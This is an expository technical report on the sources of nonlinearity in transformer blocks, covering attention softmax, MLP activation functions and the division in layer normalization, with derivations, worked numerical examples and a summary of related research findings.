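# Where the nonlinearity in a transformer block comes from: attention, MLP activations and layer normalization

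## The linear and nonlinear operations in a transformer block

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector of numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of blocks with the same layout, then uses the final vectors to predict the next token. Every block has two main parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Almost all the arithmetic in both parts is multiplication by matrices that stay fixed after training. Any sequence of such multiplications equals multiplication by a single matrix, so a network that did nothing else would gain nothing from its depth. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) note in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* that a neural network without an activation function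 is just a deep linear classifier.

The nonlinearity in a transformer block comes from the softmax in attention (and the query-key product inside it), the activation function in the MLP, and the division by the standard deviation in layer normalization. How much each contributes depends a good deal on how "nonlinear" is defined.

### The block in equations

Write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$. It has $d$ entries, 768 of them in the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's embedding (its starting vector) and the outputs of all the layers so far. In the layout that Turner (2023), in *An Introduction to Transformers*, gives as standard, one block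 computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
u_i &= \mathrm{LN}_1(x_i)\\
x_i' &= x_i + \sum_h \sum_{j\le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_O^h W_V^h\, u_j\\
v_i &= \mathrm{LN}_2(x_i')\\
x_i'' &= x_i' + W_2\,\phi(W_1 v_i + b_1) + b_2
\end{aligned}
$$

LN is layer normalization, or LayerNorm. It takes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the $d$ entries of a single vector and returns

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_k (x_k-\mu)^2 + \epsilon}.$$

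The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The number $\sigma$ is the LayerNorm scale.

In the attention line, $h$ runs over the attention heads, which operate in parallel. The weight $A_{ij}$ sets how much position $i$ reads from position $j$. Together these weights make up the head's attention pattern:

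$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k\le i}\exp(s_{ik})}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q u_i)\cdot(W_K u_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

Here $W_Q u_i$ is the query, $W_K u_j$ is the key, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the dimension of both. The softmax exponentiates the scores $s_{ij}$ and divides each result by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights are positive and sum to one. The sums stop at $j=i$ because a model that predicts the next token must not see it. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) writes the same restriction as a score of minus infinity for every later position. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ (the QK circuit) determine which positions a head attends to, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ (the OV circuit) determine what information it moves from them.

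In the MLP, $W_1$ expands the vector (usually to $4d$ entries), the activation function $\phi$ acts on each entry separately, and $W_2$ maps the result back to $d$ entries.

This layout is called pre-norm because LayerNorm comes before each part and does not change the stream itself. The original 2017 transformer normalized after the addition, an order that *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) calls Post-LN. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) compares the pre-norm form, $x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, with the post-norm form, $\mathrm{LN}(x + \mathrm{Attn}(x))$. In the post-norm order, the stream itself passes through a division twice per block, so it is no longer a plain sum of outputs.

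A pre-norm language model applies one more LayerNorm after its last block. An unembedding matrix then produces one number per vocabulary entry (the logits), and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. These steps are outside the blocks, but every component's contribution to the output passes through the last LayerNorm.

### Which steps are linear

A map $f$ is linear if it satisfies additivity, $f(x+y)=f(x)+f(y)$, and scaling, $f(cx)=c\,f(x)$, for all inputs. For example, $f(x_1,x_2) = (2x_1+x_2,\ x_2)$ is linear. It sends $(1,0)$ to $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$ to $(1,1)$, and it sends their sum $(1,1)$ to $(3,1)$, which is the sum of the two outputs. Adding a constant vector such as $(0,5)$ gives a map that fails both conditions, though subtracting the constant makes it linear again. A linear map plus a constant is called affine. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency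 of RMSNorm* (Guo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) notes that deep learning writers conventionally ignore the difference between linear and affine maps. Ignoring it is harmless for most purposes here, and "nonlinear" in this report means not affine.

A product of two inputs is the simplest nonlinear case. The map $g(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ gives 0 at $(1,0)$, 0 at $(0,1)$ and 1 at $(1,1)$, and doubling both inputs quadruples the output. But $g$ is linear in $x_1$ when $x_2$ is fixed, and much of what follows relies on this property.

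| Step | Operation | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Mean subtraction | $x-\mu$ | linear |
| Division by the LayerNorm scale | $1/\sigma(x)$ | nonlinear |
| Gain and bias | $\gamma\odot z+\beta$ | affine |
| Query-key product | $(W_Q u_i)\cdot(W_K u_j)$ | nonlinear |
| Softmax | scores to weights | nonlinear |
| Value and output matrices | $W_O W_V u_j$ | linear |
| MLP matrices and biases | $W_1 v+b_1$ and $W_2 a+b_2$ | affine |
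| Activation function | $\phi$ | nonlinear |
| Residual addition | $x + \text{output}$ | linear |

Mean subtraction, unlike the division, is linear. The mean changes with the input, but it is a linear function of the entries, so subtracting it amounts to multiplying by the fixed matrix $I-\tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones. This removes the input's component along $\mathbf{1}$ and leaves the rest unchanged.

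Dividing by the standard deviation makes LayerNorm nonlinear. In two dimensions, with gain 1, bias 0 and $\epsilon$ ignored, LayerNorm sends $(3,1)$ to $(1,-1)$, because the mean is 2, the centered vector is $(1,-1)$ and its standard deviation is 1. It also sends $(6,2)$ to $(1,-1)$, whereas a linear map would have doubled the output. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), who introduced the operation in *Layer Normalization*, derive this invariance in general. Multiplying an input by a positive number scales both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by the same factor, which cancels. They consider this an advantage because it keeps activations from growing out of control during training.

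Attention has two sources of nonlinearity, the scores and the softmax applied to them. Each score is a product of two linear functions of the input vectors $u$, so doubling $u$ quadruples the scores. The softmax then makes each attention weight depend nonlinearly on all the scores in its row. The input enters nonlinearly only through the resulting attention pattern $A$, and the rest of the head is linear. Elhage and colleagues write the head's output as $(A\otimes W_OW_V)\,x$, where $A$ mixes positions and $W_OW_V$ acts on each position's vector separately.

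In the MLP, only $\phi$ is nonlinear. GPT-2 uses the GELU of Hendrycks and Gimpel, $\phi(z)=z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The survey *Three Decades of Activations* (2024) also lists a faster approximation, $z$ times the logistic sigmoid of $1.702z$. GELU is about 0.84 at 1 and about −0.16 at −1. If GELU were linear, these values would sum to its value at 0, which is 0, but they sum to about 0.68.

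Many newer models, the Llama family among them, use a gated MLP with the name SwiGLU:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(v) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}v)\odot W_{\text{up}}v\big),$$

where SiLU is $z$ times the logistic sigmoid of $z$. Shazeer proposed it in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), along with several relatives, and found that they improved on ordinary MLPs; as *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) recounts, he credited the improvement to "divine benevolence". Deleting the activation from SwiGLU does not make it linear, because the product of gate and up projections remains. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a Llama-style model with 34 million parameters that predicted text about as well without the activation as with it, and attributes this to the product and to the normalization. So the activation function and the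 MLP's nonlinearity are the same thing in GPT-2 but not in Llama.

### Folding LayerNorm into its neighbours

Because most of LayerNorm is affine, one can merge most of it into adjacent matrices without changing what the model computes. Let $z=(x-\mu)/\sigma$ and let $W$ and $b$ be the weights and bias of whatever comes next: the query, key or value projection, or $W_1$ in the MLP. Then

$$W(\gamma\odot z+\beta)+b = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\big)z + (W\beta+b).$$

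The gain is now part of a new matrix and the bias part of a new bias. Mean subtraction can be folded forward in the same way, or backward into the layers that write to the stream. Guo and colleagues fold it backward by replacing each such layer's weight matrix $W$ with $(I-\tfrac1m\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top)W$, where $m$ is the number of outputs, so that the layer's output always has mean zero. A sum of vectors with mean zero also has mean zero, so in a residual network each branch can be treated separately. The mean subtraction in LayerNorm then changes nothing.

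What remains is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper replacement:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)},\qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac1d\textstyle\sum_k x_k^2}.$$

On vectors with mean zero, RMSNorm's division is the same as LayerNorm's. Guo and colleagues report that their conversion speeds up whole models by 2% to 12% with no change in predictions. Models with RMSNorm, such as Llama, omit only the mean subtraction, which is linear. They keep the nonlinear division, which fails the scaling test in the same way as LayerNorm's. Since $\mathrm{RMS}(cx)=c\,\mathrm{RMS}(x)$ for positive $c$, multiplying the input by $c$ leaves the output unchanged.

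The division by $\sigma$ resists folding because $\sigma$ is a different number for every vector. A comparison with batch normalization (BatchNorm), an older method common in image models, shows what would be needed. During training BatchNorm computes a mean and variance for each feature across a batch of examples. At inference, as Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, specify, it uses fixed estimates of both, so that each feature becomes

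$$y=\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x]+\epsilon}}\,x+\Big(\beta-\frac{\gamma\,\mathrm{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x]+\epsilon}}\Big).$$

After training, every symbol in BatchNorm except $x$ is a constant, so the operation is affine and can be merged into the neighbouring matrix. LayerNorm computes its statistics from each input vector, both during and after training. Ba and colleagues observe that BatchNorm with fixed statistics only reparameterizes the original network, whereas LayerNorm does not.

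Elhage and colleagues point out that the first LayerNorm in their models is an exception. It acts directly on token embeddings, with no positional information mixed in, so it has only one possible input per vocabulary entry, and one can normalize the whole embedding table in advance. They treat the division in every other LayerNorm as a scalar that reweights all the paths through it. A scalar commutes with matrix multiplication, so it doesn't complicate the algebra along any one path, but it makes paths through different layers hard to compare.

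### Three questions in one

"How nonlinear is it?" can mean at least three things, and the experiments on transformers divide along these lines.

A nonlinear map can become linear when some quantities are frozen, that is, recorded in one run and treated as constants afterwards. For example, the product $x_1x_2$ is linear in $x_1$ when $x_2$ is held fixed. We can use algebra to determine exactly whether freezing makes a map linear, but we learn little from this about cases where the frozen quantity would have changed. Direct logit attribution, a common tool for estimating what a component contributes to the logits, works this way. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes it as using a stored LayerNorm scale, which makes the final LayerNorm linear.

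One can also use the map's gradient at a particular input to predict its output at nearby inputs. Nothing is frozen in this case, so the gradient accounts for changes in the scale or the attention pattern. The prediction is good for small enough changes to the input but may be bad for the large ones that experimenters make.

Another way to measure a component's linearity is to test how well a single linear map, the same for every input, approximates it. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, collected the inputs and outputs of each MLP in GPT-2 over tens of thousands of tokens, fitted an affine map by least squares, and measured how much of the variance in held-out outputs it explained. The share ranged from 0.22 to 0.996 across layers. All twelve MLPs use the same GELU, so this variation depends on the trained weights and the inputs, and can't be predicted from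 the formula alone.

The answers can differ even for one operation. Doubling $x$ in the division $x/\sigma(x)$ leaves the output unchanged, because $\sigma(x)$ doubles too. The gradient correctly predicts no change, while freezing $\sigma$ at its old value predicts an output twice as large. A fixed map that divides every vector by the average $\sigma$ may do very well on real text if $\sigma$ hardly varies from token to token, but badly if it varies tenfold. The result of such a fit therefore applies only to the kind of inputs used to make it. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that the fraction of variance explained by linear fits to blocks of Mistral 7B fell from 0.94 to 0.60 as linear maps replaced five blocks in sequence, partly because each replacement changed the inputs to later blocks.

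The residual addition can also make linear fits to whole blocks misleading. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) compared the residual stream before and after each layer in GPT, Llama, OPT and other models. Their linearity score is 1 minus the smallest share of the (centered and normalized) output that a linear map leaves unexplained. The scores were near 0.99, but linearity dropped markedly when they subtracted the incoming stream and scored only what the layer had added. They attribute much of the high score to each layer's output being small relative to the stream it is added to.

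The residual addition can make a block look almost perfectly linear even when the block's contribution is entirely nonlinear. Suppose a block adds a vector one tenth as long as the stream, and no linear map can predict any part of that vector. Copying the input to the output still leaves only about 1% of the squared length unexplained, for a score of 0.99. Turner's description of each stage as a "mild non-linear transformation" is fair in this sense, and he adds that the mild changes compose into large ones over many layers. Because the residual addition can hide these changes, it is better to examine attention, the MLP and LayerNorm one at a time without it.

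### Loss and perplexity

When researchers freeze, replace or remove an operation, they usually report the damage as a change in cross-entropy loss or in perplexity. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position $t$. Over $N$ positions,

$$L=-\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p_t,\qquad \mathrm{PPL}=e^{L}.$$

The loss $L$ is in nats, the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. Perplexity is easier to picture: a model with perplexity 12 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 12 tokens. Adding to the loss multiplies the perplexity, so a relative rise in perplexity of $r$ corresponds to a loss increase of

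$$\Delta L=\ln(1+r).$$

A 2.6% rise in perplexity is a loss increase of $\ln 1.026$, or about 0.026 nats. For changes this small, each hundredth of a nat is roughly one percent. This approximation fails for large changes, since doubling the perplexity adds 0.69 nats. Baroni and colleagues report a loss of 2.4799 for a fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (the largest GPT-2) on web text and 2.5052 for a version without LayerNorm. The perplexities are about 11.9 and 12.2, a rise of 2.6%.

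Some papers, including Whipp's, report perplexity changes in points. Converting these changes to nats requires the starting perplexity, because a one-point increase is 0.049 nats for a model that starts at 20 and 0.020 nats for a model that starts at 50.

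## How each operation departs from linearity

The softmax, the activation function and the division in LayerNorm all have formulas short enough to differentiate by hand. The derivative of each is a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output entry with respect to every input entry. Multiplying the Jacobian by a change in the input gives a linear prediction of the change in the output, which one can compare with the actual change.

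LayerNorm divides a whole vector by a single number computed from that vector. The softmax can switch an attention head from one source token to another, and the MLP's activation function applies a nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately. Linear approximations to these three operations therefore fail under quite different changes to the input.

### LayerNorm

Without its gain, bias and $\epsilon$, layer normalization maps $x$ to $\hat x=z/\sigma$, where $z=Px$ is the centered vector and $P=I-\tfrac1d\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ is the matrix that subtracts the mean. Since $\sigma=\|z\|/\sqrt d$, the normalized vector $\hat x$ always has length $\sqrt d$.

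The only real work in the Jacobian is the derivative of $\sigma$. Differentiating $\sigma^2=z^\top z/d$ gives $2\sigma\,d\sigma=2z^\top P\,dx/d$. Because $z$ has mean zero already, $z^\top P=z^\top$, and so

$$d\sigma=\tfrac1d\,\hat x^\top dx.$$

The quotient rule then gives

$$d\hat x=\frac{P\,dx}{\sigma}-\frac{z\,d\sigma}{\sigma^2}=\frac1\sigma\Big(I-\tfrac1d\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top-\tfrac1d\hat x\hat x^\top\Big)dx.$$

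*KiteNorm* (2026) proves that the matrix in brackets is an orthogonal projection, so it removes the directions $\mathbf 1$ and $\hat x$ and leaves the rest unchanged. In the smallest GPT-2, LayerNorm only multiplies a small change along any of the other 766 directions by $1/\sigma$.

If $\sigma$ is frozen, the $d\sigma$ term drops out and the Jacobian is $\tfrac1\sigma(I-\tfrac1d\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top)$. *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* (2019) derives this form for networks whose training ignores the derivative of $\sigma$. The frozen map and the true derivative agree on every direction except that of the vector itself, along which the true derivative is zero.

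The factor $1/\sigma$ is large for short vectors. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) keeps $\epsilon$ in the calculation and finds that the Jacobian can stretch a change in the input by a factor of at most $1/\sqrt\epsilon$, about 316 for the common choice $\epsilon=10^{-5}$.

For changes of any size, suppose one adds to $z$ a centered vector that is $t$ times as long and has cosine $c$ with it. The scale then changes by the factor

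$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}}{\sigma}=\sqrt{1+2ct+t^2}.$$

Adding an orthogonal vector ($c=0$) with 10% of the original's length multiplies the divisor in layer normalization by $\sqrt{1.01}$, a rise of 0.5%. If the added vector points the same way as the original ($c=1$), the factor is exactly 1.1, which cancels the growth of the vector.

Deleting part of the input changes how LayerNorm scales the rest. Suppose $z=a+b$, where $a$ and $b$ are orthogonal and $b$ is half as long as $z$. Removing $b$ leaves a vector $\sqrt{1-0.25}=0.866$ times as long as $z$, so LayerNorm multiplies $a$ by an extra $1/0.866$, or 1.15. The table compares the true output with the two approximations.

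| Change to the centered vector | True output | Frozen scale | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an orthogonal vector 10% as long | everything shrinks by 0.5% | no shrinkage | no shrinkage |
| Lengthen the vector by 10% | no change | grows by 10% | no change |
| Delete $b$, with half the length | $a$ grows by 15% | $a$ stays as it was | $a$ grows by 25%, and a quarter of $b$ remains |
| Replace the vector with an orthogonal one of the same length | the new vector | the new vector | the sum of the old and the new |

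The gradient approximation is more accurate when a vector only changes length, and the frozen-scale approximation is more accurate when one vector replaces another of the same length. The gradient goes wrong in the last row because the replacement involves subtracting the old vector, and the derivative along that vector is zero. The estimate therefore includes the effect of adding the new vector but omits the effect of removing the old one. Baroni and colleagues mention these vanishing derivatives as a reason to expect errors from attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing activations.

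The first row gives the main reason to treat LayerNorm as nearly linear. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.036, so a random change to a vector is close to orthogonal to it. A change with a tenth of the vector's length moves the scale by less than 1%. The residual stream is a sum of many contributions, and if most of them are short and unrelated to the total, adding or removing one of these hardly affects $\sigma$.

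That argument works for small changes but fails quickly as they grow. Deleting an orthogonal component with 10% of the stream's length amplifies the rest by 0.5%. The amplification is 15% at half the length and 40% at 70%, and at 90% the rest more than doubles. Trained components also need not write in random directions. One that partly cancels the existing stream has a negative cosine with it, so its effect on the scale is first-order in its length.

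Even a 0.5% change in scale can matter if the quantity of interest is small. Suppose a component writes a vector orthogonal to the rest of the stream and a tenth as long, and contributes 0.2 to some logit while the rest contributes 30. Removing the component lowers the scale by 0.5%, which raises the rest's contribution to 30.15. The logit falls from 30.2 to 30.15, a drop of 0.05. Freezing the scale would give a drop of 0.2, which predicts the whole logit to within 0.5% but overstates the component's effect by a factor of four. The error comes from the rest of the stream, so it doesn't shrink in proportion to the component's own contribution to that logit.

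### Attention

Since a head is linear once its attention pattern is fixed, only the pattern needs a closer look. Write $p$ for one position's row of it, and start with the query-key product that supplies the scores. Changing the query by $\Delta q$ and the key by $\Delta k$ changes their product by

$$\Delta q\cdot k+q\cdot\Delta k+\Delta q\cdot\Delta k.$$

The gradient contains the first two terms and omits the third. Suppose a head responds to matching features, and a feature is absent from both tokens in one prompt but present in both in another. In a head of dimension 64, if the query and key each go from 0 to 6 along a shared direction, the score rises by $36/\sqrt{64}=4.5$. Adding the feature to only one token doesn't change the score, so the gradient at the first prompt predicts no effect from adding it to both.

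For the softmax, write $\ln p_i=s_i-\ln\sum_k e^{s_k}$. The derivative of the last term with respect to $s_j$ is $p_j$, so

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial s_j}=p_i(\delta_{ij}-p_j),\qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial s}=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top,$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. Each row of this matrix sums to zero, because adding the same number to all the scores leaves the weights unchanged. If one weight is 1 and the others are 0, the whole matrix is zero.

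*LASER* (2024), which proposes a change to attention so that gradients flow through it more easily, works through the case of two source tokens. The weight on the favoured token then depends only on the gap between the two scores: $p=1/(1+e^{-\text{gap}})$, with derivative $p(1-p)$. At a gap of 5, the weight is 0.9933 and the derivative is 0.0066. A linear estimate from this derivative is that closing the gap lowers the weight by $5\times0.0066$, or about 0.03, but the weight actually falls by 0.49, to 0.5.

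| Score gap | Weight on the favoured token | Predicted move when the gap closes | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.033 | 0.493 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 | 0.500 |

The flattening of the softmax at large gaps is called saturation. Because of it, the gradient at a large gap underestimates the effect of closing the gap, and the gradient at equal scores overestimates the effect of opening one. At equal scores, the derivative has its maximum of 0.25, so a linear estimate for opening a gap of 5 raises the weight by 1.25, from 0.5 to 1.75, though no attention weight can exceed 1.

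*Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (2026) shows that, in general, the softmax Jacobian shrinks exponentially with the gap between scores. If one score exceeds each of the other $n-1$ by at least $g$, the others share a total weight of at most $(n-1)e^{-g}$. Because of the factor $n-1$, the gap needed to saturate a head grows with the number of source tokens. With two tokens, a gap of 5 saturates the head, giving the top score a weight of 0.993. With 999 equal competitors, the same gap gives it a weight of only 0.13, and the derivative is still 0.11. Reaching 0.993 would then require a gap of about 12. The same head can therefore be saturated early in a text and quite responsive later.

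What the head writes also depends on the values. *Echo* (2026) derives the exact Jacobian of a head's output with respect to its query, holding the keys and values fixed. Multiplying out the softmax matrix puts it in the form

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\sum_j p_j\,(v_j-\bar v)(k_j-\bar k)^\top,$$

where $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the keys and values and $\bar k$ and $\bar v$ are their averages under the attention weights. This is a covariance between values and keys. It vanishes when all the weight is on one token, as *Echo* points out, and it also vanishes when the attended tokens carry the same value. With two source tokens the output is $v_2+p(v_1-v_2)$, so even a complete switch of attention has no effect if $v_1=v_2$.

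Attention's departure from linearity is harder to judge from its formula than LayerNorm's. A change 10% as long as the input vector has little effect on LayerNorm's scaling unless it is aligned with that vector. The same change may have no effect on an attention head or may redirect it entirely, depending on the gaps between attention scores and on whether the change lies in directions that the QK circuit reads.

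### The MLP

In an ordinary MLP, write $a_k$ for the input to the activation function at hidden unit $k$, $r_k$ for the corresponding row of $W_1$ and $w_k$ for the corresponding column of $W_2$. The Jacobian is

$$W_2\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\phi'(a)\big)\,W_1=\sum_k\phi'(a_k)\,w_kr_k^\top.$$

Each hidden unit in the MLP responds to its input along one direction and adds to the output along another. The slope of its activation function, $\phi'(a_k)$, sets how strongly a small change along the first direction affects the output along the second. If none of these slopes changes with the input, the MLP is affine. For each token, every MLP in the smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 such slopes, while the LayerNorm before it has a single input-dependent scale.

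ReLU, an older activation function that returns $\max(0,z)$, has a slope of 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. An MLP with ReLU is therefore exactly affine within any region of inputs where no unit changes sign. GELU replaces the corner at zero with a smooth curve. Near zero, $\Phi(z)\approx\tfrac12+0.4z$, so

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z)=z\,\Phi(z)\approx\tfrac z2+0.4z^2.$$

At $z=0.5$, this approximation gives 0.350, and the true value is 0.346. Far from zero, GELU is close to ReLU. It is about 2.996 at $z=3$ and −0.004 at $z=-3$, where ReLU is 3 and 0.

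ReLU and GELU can each be split into a linear part, $z/2$, and a nonlinear remainder. The remainder is $|z|/2$ for ReLU and $z(\Phi(z)-\tfrac12)$ for GELU. Both remainders are even functions, and GELU's looks like an absolute value with a rounded bottom. For GELU at $z=0.1$, the linear part is 0.05 and the remainder is 0.004. At $z=1$ they are 0.5 and 0.34, and for much larger $z$ they are nearly equal.

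The accuracy of a linear approximation therefore depends on where the unit's inputs lie. If a unit's input moves from 2 to 3, its output rises by 1.04, and the gradient at 2 predicts 1.09. If the input moves from −2 to 2, the output rises by 2.00, but the gradient at −2 predicts a fall of 0.34 because GELU slopes slightly downward there. A unit behaves almost linearly if its input stays well above zero, well below it, or very close to it. If the input moves back and forth between well above and well below zero, no single straight line fits the unit well on both sides.

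A SwiGLU hidden unit computes $\mathrm{SiLU}(a)\,b$, where $a$ is the unit's gate input and $b$ its up-projection input. Llama's MLPs have no biases, so both are linear functions of the MLP's input $v$. When $a$ is near zero, $\mathrm{SiLU}(a)\approx a/2$, so the unit's output is roughly $ab/2$, which is quadratic in $v$ with no linear term. When $a$ is large and positive, the output is roughly $ab$, which is also quadratic. The unit is nearly linear in any useful sense only when $a$ is large and negative, where its output is close to zero.

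With $a=b=0.2$, a SwiGLU unit outputs 0.022. Doubling both inputs raises the output to 0.096, 4.4 times as much. Going from $a=b=5$ to $a=b=10$ multiplies the output by 4.0, whereas GELU's output only doubles over the same range. Extrapolating from the gradient of a pure quadratic predicts that doubling the input triples the output, when it actually quadruples, so the prediction is a quarter too low even far from the bend in SiLU. As in the ordinary MLP, freezing the nonlinear factor leaves a linear function, here linear in $b$ once $\mathrm{SiLU}(a)$ is frozen.

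In a working transformer, the MLP's input rarely just doubles, because LayerNorm or RMSNorm has already divided out its length. The inputs to the hidden units change when the residual stream changes direction. One can't simply add up the nonlinearity of the separate operations, because normalization removes changes in length before they reach the MLP or the attention scores.

### What LayerNorm can compute in principle

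The small numbers for LayerNorm above are for vectors with hundreds of entries. In two dimensions, LayerNorm is far from linear. The directions $\mathbf 1$ and $\hat x$ span the whole space, so the derivative is zero wherever it exists. Given the input $(t,-t)$, LayerNorm returns $(1,-1)$ when $t$ is positive and $(-1,1)$ when $t$ is negative, so its first entry is the sign of $t$.

With one more dimension it can produce smooth curves. LayerNorm on three entries can imitate division by the length on two entries, if suitable linear maps stand before and after it. Take the pair $(t,1)$ and divide it by its length:

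$$\Big(\frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2+1}},\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{t^2+1}}\Big).$$

The first entry is an S-shaped curve, much like classical activation functions. The second has the same value at $t$ and $-t$, so it distinguishes extreme inputs from ordinary ones.

In *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, Winsor (2022) made this case to interpretability researchers, who had mostly treated the operation as harmless. He describes two ways to use it, which he calls stretching and folding. Stretching uses a linear map to lengthen one coordinate before the division. On the unit circle, multiplying the first coordinate by 5 and normalizing again sends 0.2 to 0.71 and 0.6 to 0.97, so points bunch up near -1 and 1. Winsor's example is a temperature that becomes "hot" or "cold". Folding shifts the points before the division and works like an absolute value, grouping very hot with very cold and separating both from mild.

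Winsor then trained small networks that had normalization as their only nonlinearity. A network of width 3 learned to separate two interleaved spirals, and another learned to classify points on a sphere divided into eight alternating parts. He also reports that an MLP with LayerNorm in place of an activation function can classify MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. These are toy networks, and he left the link to large models for later work.

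Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024) proved theorems about folding in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*. Their simplest example is the exclusive-or problem, in which no linear classifier can separate the points $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ from $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. They rotate the square by 45 degrees, so that the horizontal coordinates are 0 for the first pair and ±0.71 for the second. Then they set every vertical coordinate to 0.5 and divide each point by its length. The vertical coordinate is now 1 for the first pair and 0.58 for the second, so a threshold on it separates the pairs.

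Repeating such folds gives their main result. A network made only of linear maps and LayerNorm, with three neurons per layer and a number of layers proportional to $m$, can correctly classify any $m$ samples with any labels. The proof for two classes places the samples on a line and repeatedly folds it so that two samples with the same label land on the same point, without merging samples with different labels. Each fold reduces the number of distinct points by at least one, so at most $m-2$ folds are needed. With more than two classes, a fold can merge points with different labels, so the proof adds a step that rearranges the points first.

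This is an existence proof with hand-picked weights, so it doesn't show whether training would find them. Ni and colleagues tested that by training networks on randomly labeled images from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. Random labels contain no pattern, so accuracy on the training images measures how much a network can fit. A linear classifier reached 18.5%. Networks of width 256 with LayerNorm and no activation function reached 55.9%, but with BatchNorm in place of LayerNorm they did no better than the linear classifier.

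They also removed the ReLU from a ResNet, a common type of image network, and trained it on the true labels. Test accuracy was 39.3% with BatchNorm and 62.9% with LayerNorm. It rose to 86.7% when they split the 128 channels at each image position into 16 groups and normalized every group separately.

The gain from grouping is consistent with the algebra, since a divisor shared by eight entries responds more strongly to each one than a divisor shared by 128. Ni and colleagues support this with a measure of curvature, the sum of the squares of all second derivatives. They prove that this sum is at least $d/8$ times as large for normalization in groups of four as for LayerNorm on the full vector, or at least 96 times as large when $d=768$. They concede that using the sum to measure nonlinearity rests on intuition.

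*Parallel Layer Normalization for Universal Approximation* (Ni, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same group, studies networks with a single normalization step between two affine layers. If that step is one LayerNorm across the full width, no such network, however wide, can approximate $\cos(\pi x)$ with a maximum error below 1, the same error as a network that always outputs zero. With enough small LayerNorms side by side instead, the network can approximate any continuous function, as networks with ordinary activation functions can.

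A transformer uses the weaker arrangement, with one division across the full width of the stream before each attention layer and each MLP, and it can only make up for this through depth. All these constructions also apply a freely chosen linear map before the division, which lets them discard everything except the two or three coordinates that matter, whereas a pre-norm transformer applies the division directly to the residual stream. For a feature of size $t$ in a stream whose other components have total length $R$, the folding curve is $1/\sqrt{t^2+R^2}$. This is almost flat unless $t$ is comparable to $R$, and a feature with a tenth of the length of everything else changes it by the same 0.5% as before.

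*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) argues that LayerNorm can also help attention directly. A head ranks source tokens by the dot product of their vectors with its query. If those vectors were the points 1, 2 and 3 on a line, a positive query would score 3 highest and a negative one would score 1 highest, so no query could select 2. In general, a head can't give its highest score to a vector that lies inside the convex hull of the others (the smallest convex region that contains them). After LayerNorm, all the vectors have the same length, so none lies inside the hull of the others, and a query that points toward any one of them can select it.

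Brody and colleagues trained a four-layer model based on GPT-2 on Wikipedia, with and without the division. Without it, 32% to 51% of the vectors entering each attention layer were impossible to select. The division reduced that share to zero, and the model's loss was also lower. However, the stream in this model had only eight dimensions. Brody and colleagues report that such effects are less evident in larger models, and they expect vectors to fall inside the hull of the others less often as the dimension grows.

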